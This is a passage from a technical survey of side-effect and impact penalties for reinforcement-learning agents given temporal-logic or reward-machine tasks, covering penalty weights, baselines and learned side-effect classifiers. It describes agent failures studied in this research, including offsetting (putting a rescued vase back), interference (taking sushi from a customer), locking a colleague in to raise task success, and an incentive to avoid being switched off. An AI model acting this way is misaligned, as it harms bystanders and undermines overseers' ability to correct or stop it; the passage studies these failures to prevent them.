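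A program can compute each pₖ by combining a model of the person's surroundings with the automaton for ψₖ, just as it would for the robot's own task. If the person is already partway through an errand, the calculation has to start from the automaton state that matches their progress.

Loss of ability is harder to measure for formulas about infinite runs, because many learning methods use discounted rewards for them. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) states that the return is then, in general, only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. The difference between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true loss of ability, so the robot might be penalized for harmless actions or escape a penalty for harmful ones.

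Satisfaction probability also doesn't reflect delay. If the robot locks the colleague in but the lock opens by itself after an hour, the probability of F outside is still 1. The salt on the top shelf doesn't change the probability either, as long as the next cook can eventually fetch a ladder. Adding a deadline to the formula or discounting later steps makes such delays count.

#### The closest published methods

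*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2023) expresses both duties and rights as LTLf formulas. A duty is a task the agent must complete, and a right is one it must remain able to complete if it chooses. For example, a robot has to clean a series of rooms but must always be able to recharge its battery. The paper's algorithm computes the states from which the agent can still guarantee both the duty and the right, and produces a strategy that never leaves those states. This takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does ordinary LTLf synthesis.

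This method protects the agent's own abilities, and an ability counts only if the agent can guarantee success whatever the environment does. In the locked-room example, the colleague might always block the corridor, so the robot can't guarantee a delivery while the colleague is free. The robot can fulfil the duty only by locking the colleague in, and a right to recharge the battery doesn't rule that out.

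Obliging games protect what another party is able to do. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) defines them as games in which a controller has to ensure one condition whatever the system does, while leaving the system able to cooperate in fulfilling a second. Majumdar and colleagues' requirement for the two maze robots is similar. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) impose such a requirement on a vacuum cleaner that has to visit every room provided that all the doors keep opening. The vacuum cleaner may not block a door forever, and it adapts to the doors that actually open.

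These methods treat an ability as either preserved or lost. No published work appears to penalise a reinforcement-learning agent for reducing the maximum probability of satisfying other tasks written in LTL or as reward machines.

### The vocabulary and the task list

None of these measures can detect damage that does not change the information it uses. The table applies them to the broken vase, assuming the breakage has no other consequences. In the middle column, the model includes the vase, but no written task depends on it.

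| Measure | Vase in the model only | Vase missing from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent side effects | Counts the breakage | 0 |
| Goal or policy side effects | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks over all states | Counts the breakage | 0 |
| Attainable utility with random rewards over states | Almost certainly counts it | 0 |
| Rewards that depend on other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in satisfaction probability | 0 | 0 |

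A count of changed variables therefore covers only the variables in the model, and a measure of ability covers only the tasks on its list. Generating the tasks automatically prevents the designer from forgetting the vase, but a program can generate tasks only from states that the model distinguishes. A generated list also includes many tasks that nobody will ever want to do, such as those that require the note on the desk to be intact.

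A handwritten list of abilities can be shorter than a list of prohibitions, because one ability, such as leaving the building, may depend on many variables. But the model has to represent how each variable affects the person, and somebody has to think to list the ability.

### Changes to what people believe

Suppose a colleague sees the robot carry the vase out of the room and goes home before the robot returns it. Every object is then back where it started, and everyone can still do everything they could before. But the colleague believes the vase is gone and buys another.

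*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to somebody's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not explicitly specify. The change may leave someone with a false belief, as with the vase, or in ignorance, as when a robot moves objects and people no longer know where they are. A true belief can also do harm, for instance if a robot reveals a surprise party.

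The considerate reward can be adapted to a person who can't observe everything. The person's expected return V(h, s) then depends on both the history h of what they have observed and the final state s, because the history determines what they will do and the state determines what will happen in the environment. On its last step, the robot receives an additional reward proportional to the expected value of V(h, s).

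They tested this in a simulated kitchen and compared it with two other rewards, one that ignored the person and one that assumed the person could see everything. The table shows how much additional reward the person received because of the robot's choices.

| Situation | Robot's reward ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot considers what the person observes |
|---|---|---|---|
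| The person looks for dishes, then checks the other cupboard | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person looks for utensils, then checks the other cupboard | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The person looks for dishes in only one cupboard | Task not completed | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

In the first three cases, the robot that considered the person's observations put everything back where the person expected to find it. In the fourth, it went around the warning sign instead of knocking it over. In the last, it closed the cupboard, which kept the person from seeing the expired food, eating it and getting sick.

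Measuring the best that somebody could do can miss the problem for a person who checks only one cupboard. If the robot moves the dishes to the other cupboard, some sequence of actions still reaches them, so there is no goal side effect. The highest achievable satisfaction probability is also unchanged if it is calculated as if the person knows where the dishes are. The move would count as a policy side effect, but only if the list included the policy of giving up after one cupboard.

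Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, and they call finding a realistic distribution of value functions an important challenge. Their reward penalises a person's false belief only if it lowers that person's expected return.

A designer could instead add a proposition such as "the colleague believes the vase is gone" and count it like any other fluent. But Klassen et al. point out that beliefs are largely unobservable, so the labelling function would have to infer this belief from what the colleague saw.

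## How an impact penalty combines with a staged task

A designer who wants the coffee delivered and the vase left intact has to combine a formula, which is true or false of a run, with an impact measure, which gives the run a number. The designer can subtract the weighted impact from the reward, use impact only to choose among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula, or minimise impact while keeping the probability of satisfaction at or above a set minimum. Tasks with several stages make this harder, because a robot partway through has often changed things that it will later put back or that the task requires it to change.

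### Subtracting a weighted penalty

Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 for a delivery, with a discount factor of 0.9, but loses w at delivery for every variable that differs from its initial value. Any delivery changes k variables, such as the robot's position and the charge in its battery. The route through the vase changes one more. The returns are

vase route: 0.9⁵ · (1 − (k + 1)w),

detour: 0.9⁷ · (1 − kw).

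The detour has the higher return when w is above 0.19/(1 + 0.19k). But the robot can also stand still and earn 0, so it delivers the coffee only if w is below 1/k.

| Unavoidable changes, k | Lowest useful weight | Highest useful weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.01 |

The range narrows as the model becomes more detailed, but it never closes completely. With k = 10, a designer who starts at w = 1 and repeatedly halves the weight will go from 0.125, where the robot stands still, to 0.0625, where it breaks the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that tuning in fixed steps can jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour in this way. Turner and colleagues were more hopeful that a designer could start with a cautious weight and lower it until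 the agent became effective.

Turner and colleagues' scaled penalty does at least fix the upper limit on λ at 1, whichever auxiliary rewards the designer uses. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn any auxiliary reward, and the penalty equals the scale. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal, and if λ is above 1, it never finishes.

A designer can pick a weight within the range in different ways. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) chose the weight that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. Such a measure covers only side effects that somebody already knows about. In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent still completed its current task. This rule requires no knowledge of the side effects,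 and in the coffee example it always finds a useful weight if the search is fine enough.

The designer can also remove the upper limit on w by penalizing only changes beyond the k unavoidable ones. Any w above 0.19 then works, but somebody has to calculate k.

No penalty weight can correct an impact measure that ranks outcomes wrongly. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller loses reward for every kilogram of waste. The controller therefore prefers a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. If the weight is high, the controller shuts the plant down, and if it is low, the controller keeps using the toxic reaction.

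### Putting satisfaction first

In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) object that weighted sums erase the distinction between what a task requires and what is merely desirable. In one of their examples, a computer can send a packet by two routes. On the watched route, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the risky route, a hacker steals the packet with probability p, and otherwise it arrives unread.

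If a received packet costs R and a stolen one costs S, the watched route has an average cost of R and the risky route has an average cost of pS + (1 − p)R. To make the agent choose the risky route, the designer has to make a received packet cost more than a stolen one. The designer doesn't need such odd costs with the formula G safe, because the watched route satisfies it with probability 0 and the risky route with probability 1 − p.

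Their method picks the policy with the lowest penalty among those most likely to satisfy the formula. If the penalty measures impact, the coffee robot takes the detour, because both routes satisfy the formula with certainty and the detour changes less. Nobody has to choose a weight for impact relative to the task, and the number of unavoidable changes doesn't affect the choice.

The robot still locks its colleague in because locking raises the satisfaction probability from 0.9 to 1, and under strict priority any gain in satisfaction outweighs any impact. With a weighted sum, the robot would leave the colleague free if the penalty for locking the door were above 0.1, assuming no discounting and no other changes.

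Voloshin and colleagues also average the cost only over runs that satisfy the formula. Two policies that each fail 10% of the time can therefore have the same cost, even if one of them wrecks the office whenever it fails. A designer who uses impact as the cost would have to include the failed runs.

Reversing the order, so that minimising impact comes before the goal, doesn't help because the robot then stands still. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb constraints above the goal and restore constraints below it. This avoids both extremes, but someone has to decide which constraints belong in each group.

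### Setting a threshold

If the designer requires a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9 and asks for the least impact that meets this requirement, the robot leaves its colleague free, because 0.9 is the highest probability it can achieve without locking the door. With a threshold of 0.95, a robot that may act at random locks the colleague in on half of its runs, and a deterministic robot does so on every run. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot can skip one delivery in nine to avoid the changes that making a delivery unavoidably causes.

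A designer can instead set the threshold on the reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the agent give up a limited amount of its best expected reward, called the slack, to reduce side effects. The coffee robot can take the detour only if the slack is at least 0.112, the difference between 0.590 and 0.478. Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer slack to a weighted sum partly because the two quantities may have different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. A weighted sum also needs tuning and may not guarantee how well the agent does its task. But they designed the method for side effects that are undesirable, not catastrophic. For example, they expect the owner may accept some dirt on the rug if avoiding it takes ten times as long.

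How an algorithm allocates the slack also matters. Saisubramanian and colleagues' method gives each state the total slack times 1 − γ. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this method on a robot that could protect a rug by wrapping its box, at a cost of 5. The total slack was 5 and γ was 0.99, so each state got only 0.05, and the robot never wrapped the box, even with a perfect model of the side effect. Their own method applies the limit to the whole run, and with it the robot wrapped the box and kept the rug clean.

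Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight can act as a Lagrange multiplier, set so that the weighted problem has the same solution as one with a fixed threshold. A designer would probably find a threshold such as "fail at most one delivery in ten" easier to choose than a weight.

### Temporary changes

Klassen and colleagues' count of changed variables leaves out temporary changes, even dangerous ones. If the robot parks a trolley across a fire exit while it fetches the coffee, then moves the trolley back before the delivery, the trolley adds nothing to the count, although nobody could have used the exit in the meantime.

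Charging for differences on every step would catch this, but it would also penalise changes that the formula requires. Suppose the robot has to take a crate of 20 books off a shelf, dust the shelf and put the crate back:

F(empty ∧ F(dusted ∧ F full)).

The robot receives an undiscounted reward of 1 at the end, and loses w on every step for each book that is out of place and each vase that is broken. If the 20 books are off the shelf for 30 steps, the penalty for them is 600w, so the robot does the job only if w is below 1/600. Breaking a vase on the last step then adds a penalty of less than 0.002.

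The penalty can even encourage the robot to break things. Suppose a shortcut through a vase saves one step while the books are off the shelf. This reduces the penalty by 20w, but the broken vase adds w on each step from then on. With fewer than 20 steps left, the robot does better by breaking the vase, whatever weight w the designer chooses.

A general reward machine can avoid this problem because its reward may depend on the current stage. The designer can leave the books out of the penalty during the dusting stage and count them again at the end. In effect, the designer writes a separate permission list for each stage.

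### Undoing a delivery

If "delivered" is true while the cup is on the colleague's desk, the formula F delivered is satisfied once the cup has been there for one step. If the run continues after the delivery and the penalty compares the last state with the first, the robot can then lower the penalty by carrying the cup back to the kitchen, and the formula remains satisfied. When an agent undoes its own effects to reduce a penalty, researchers call it offsetting.

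The formula F G delivered removes this incentive, because the cup then has to be on the desk at the end of the run.

Krakovna and colleagues propose a similar repair for rewards, which is to pay the agent in every state where the task is complete instead of only at the moment of completion. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects in those states.
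- Some tasks have no distinct state in which they are complete.
- An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The formula F G delivered avoids the last problem if the robot earns a single reward for the whole run and the cup stays where it is, because switching the robot off doesn't remove the cup. But the formula becomes false if the colleague takes the cup to the sink before the run ends, so the robot has a reason to guard the cup. As with the vase, the author can avoid this by restricting only the robot's own moves with F delivered ∧ G ¬robot_removes.

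### Consequences that the task is meant to have

Suppose a robot brings medicine to a patient, who takes it and recovers. The specification covers the delivery but not the recovery, so an impact measure that includes the patient's health counts the recovery as a change. The robot could lower its penalty by leaving the medicine in the room but out of the patient's reach. This satisfies F G delivered if "delivered" means only that the medicine is in the room.

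Lindner and colleagues attribute harmful offsetting to omissions of this kind. A task's consequences are often the reason for doing it, but nobody can assign a reward to all of them. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph of the environment to identify everything the goal state causes. The agent would then leave those consequences alone but could still undo its other effects. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a single goal state, which include many tasks with several stages. Exempting everything the goal causes would also exempt harmful consequences, such as an allergic reaction to the medicine.

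### Choosing a baseline

So far, the penalty has compared the world with its initial state. This is one of three common baselines:

- The **starting-state** baseline is the state in which the run began.
- The **inaction** baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The **stepwise inaction** baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only.

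An impact penalty with a starting-state baseline can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. This gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes, a behavior researchers call interference. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in 2018 with a plate of sushi on a conveyor belt and a customer waiting at the end. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching a goal, and getting there took equally long whether or not it touched the sushi. The agent took the sushi off the belt when the starting-state baseline was combined with a penalty for making other states harder to reach.

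In their 2020 paper, they define interference formally by setting the task reward to zero, so that only the reward for low impact remains. An incentive to interfere exists if any policy then earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing. For example, suppose the sushi is uneaten at first and will be eaten on the next step unless the agent intervenes, and that nobody can restore it afterwards. If the agent earns a reward for remaining able to reach either state, it interferes whenever

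F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) · F(eaten),

where F is the probability that a future task requires that state. With γ = 0.99, the agent leaves the customer alone only if tasks that require eaten sushi are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that require uneaten sushi. In their experiments, the future-task agent took the sushi in every episode without an inaction baseline and in none with one. When a neural network estimated the values, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05 per episode.

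An inaction baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes the result of its own task. In a 2018 test, an agent earned a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent was penalized for the intact vase on every later step. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

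With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change. It therefore gains nothing by putting the vase back, but it also has no reason to undo changes that it should undo. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise method simulates what happens next, so it penalizes the agent for the broken vase when the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The baseline then includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

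| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Rescued vase | Open front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the customer | Leaves it off the belt | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves it alone | Puts it back on the belt | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Leaves it off the belt | Leaves the door open |

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with attainable utility preservation. The version with the starting-state baseline stopped a pallet it should have left alone, and the version with the inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on its belt.

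Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so under the stepwise baseline the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, almost any movement produces a state far from the baseline. The agent then either stands still or, if the penalty weight is low enough to let it move, can cause serious damage.

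Chance events also make the baseline harder to construct. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase in 10% of runs. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone in those runs and to protect the vase in the other 90%. The baseline would therefore need the same chance events as the actual run, and it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulator.

Adding the clause G(door_opened → F door_closed) to the task formula can supply the missing reason to close the door, whatever the baseline. But whoever writes the clause has to realise that an open door matters, and an impact measure was supposed to remove that need.

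A designer could also penalise impact at the end of each reward-machine stage and then restart the inaction baseline from the current state. If a stage ends when the vase comes off the belt, the new baseline has the vase off the belt, so the robot doesn't put it back. If the whole trip to the shop is one stage, the robot closes the door. But if a stage ends as soon as the robot is outside, the new baseline includes the open door and the vase that the wind will break, so the robot leaves the door open. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on where the designer divides the task.

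### What the agent has to keep track of

An agent with a reward machine learns over pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. A penalty that compares s with a baseline state b can differ between two visits to the same pair because b can differ, so the agent may have to learn over triples (s, u, b). The office with one vase has 216 states, and its reward machine has two non-terminal states, so there are 432 pairs but up to 216 × 2 × 216 = 93,312 triples.

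The real number is often much smaller. If every episode starts in the same state and nothing changes unless the agent acts, the inaction baseline b is constant and the agent doesn't need to track it. If a conveyor belt moves by itself, b changes on every step, and the agent has to track either b or the time. The stepwise baseline doesn't need this extra memory, because the agent can work it out from the state before its latest action. The penalty is then an ordinary function of state and action, which standard algorithms can handle.

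### Tasks without an end

Voloshin and colleagues use the formula G F(office ∧ X F coffee) for a robot that must go back and forth between the office and the coffee room forever. A run of this task has no last state to compare with the first, so the designer might use the average penalty per step instead.

The penalty for breaking a vase depends on the baseline. With the starting-state baseline, a broken vase adds a penalty of w at every later step, which raises the long-run average by w. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty of w applies only once, so its average over an endless run is 0. The robot can then break every vase in the building without affecting its average. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* minimises the average cost between visits, so the same would happen with its method if the cost were a one-off penalty for damage.

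Voloshin and colleagues' objective, J + λg, avoids this problem. J is the total cost before the agent settles into states that it keeps revisiting, g is the long-run average cost per step, and λ sets the balance between the two. A robot that permanently breaks a vase can never return to a state in which the vase is intact, so the breakage always occurs before the robot settles, and J includes its full cost.

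### Side effects that build up over a run

Some side effects depend on the whole history of a run. Srivastava and colleagues (2023) describe a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles. Its passenger may not mind if it splashes a pedestrian once but may object if it keeps doing so. The car's state doesn't include the number of splashes, so comparing two states can't reveal it. The designer also can't always express the harm as a fixed penalty per splash.

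Their method learns to recognise such runs from examples:

1. The agent collects complete runs, and a person or another source of feedback classifies each as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.
2. A program learns a finite-state controller from these runs. Like a reward machine, the controller reads a label on each step and moves between a few internal states, called nodes. Its transitions are random, and it gives a probability for each category when the run ends.
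3. The agent plans over pairs of a controller node and an environment state. It maximises its task reward, with one limit on the slack and another on how often each category of side effect may occur.

The tests used two 15 × 15 grids. In the box-pushing task, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as mild and dirtying more counted as severe. In the driving task, going fast through puddles for over a quarter of the route counted as mild, and doing so near pedestrians counted as severe. After training on 75 examples, an eight-node controller classified 91.4% of new box-pushing runs correctly, compared with 67% for a four-node controller. For driving, a seven-node controller trained on 300 examples reached 89.3%.

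The original policies caused a severe side effect in 95% of box-pushing runs and in every driving run. With a tolerance of zero, the new method eliminated both mild and severe side effects in 10,000 simulated runs of each task. This required a slack of 15% of the task's value for driving and 20% for box-pushing, where the program found no solution at 15%. Saisubramanian and colleagues' earlier method caused side effects in at least 94% of runs, even with a slack of 25%.

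A formula can sometimes express a limit of this kind directly. If "splash" is in the vocabulary, ¬F(splash ∧ X F(splash ∧ X F splash)) allows at most two splashes. But no finite automaton can check whether splashes made up over a quarter of a route of any length, because that requires unlimited counting. A small controller can only approximate this rule, although it was accurate enough here for the planner to avoid the side effects.

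The learned controller still depends on its labels. Srivastava and colleagues assume that someone supplies a labelling function, and theirs includes propositions for puddles, pedestrians and high speed. Without the proposition for puddles near pedestrians, a run that soaks people could have the same label trace as a harmless one, and feedback could not then teach the controller to tell them apart.
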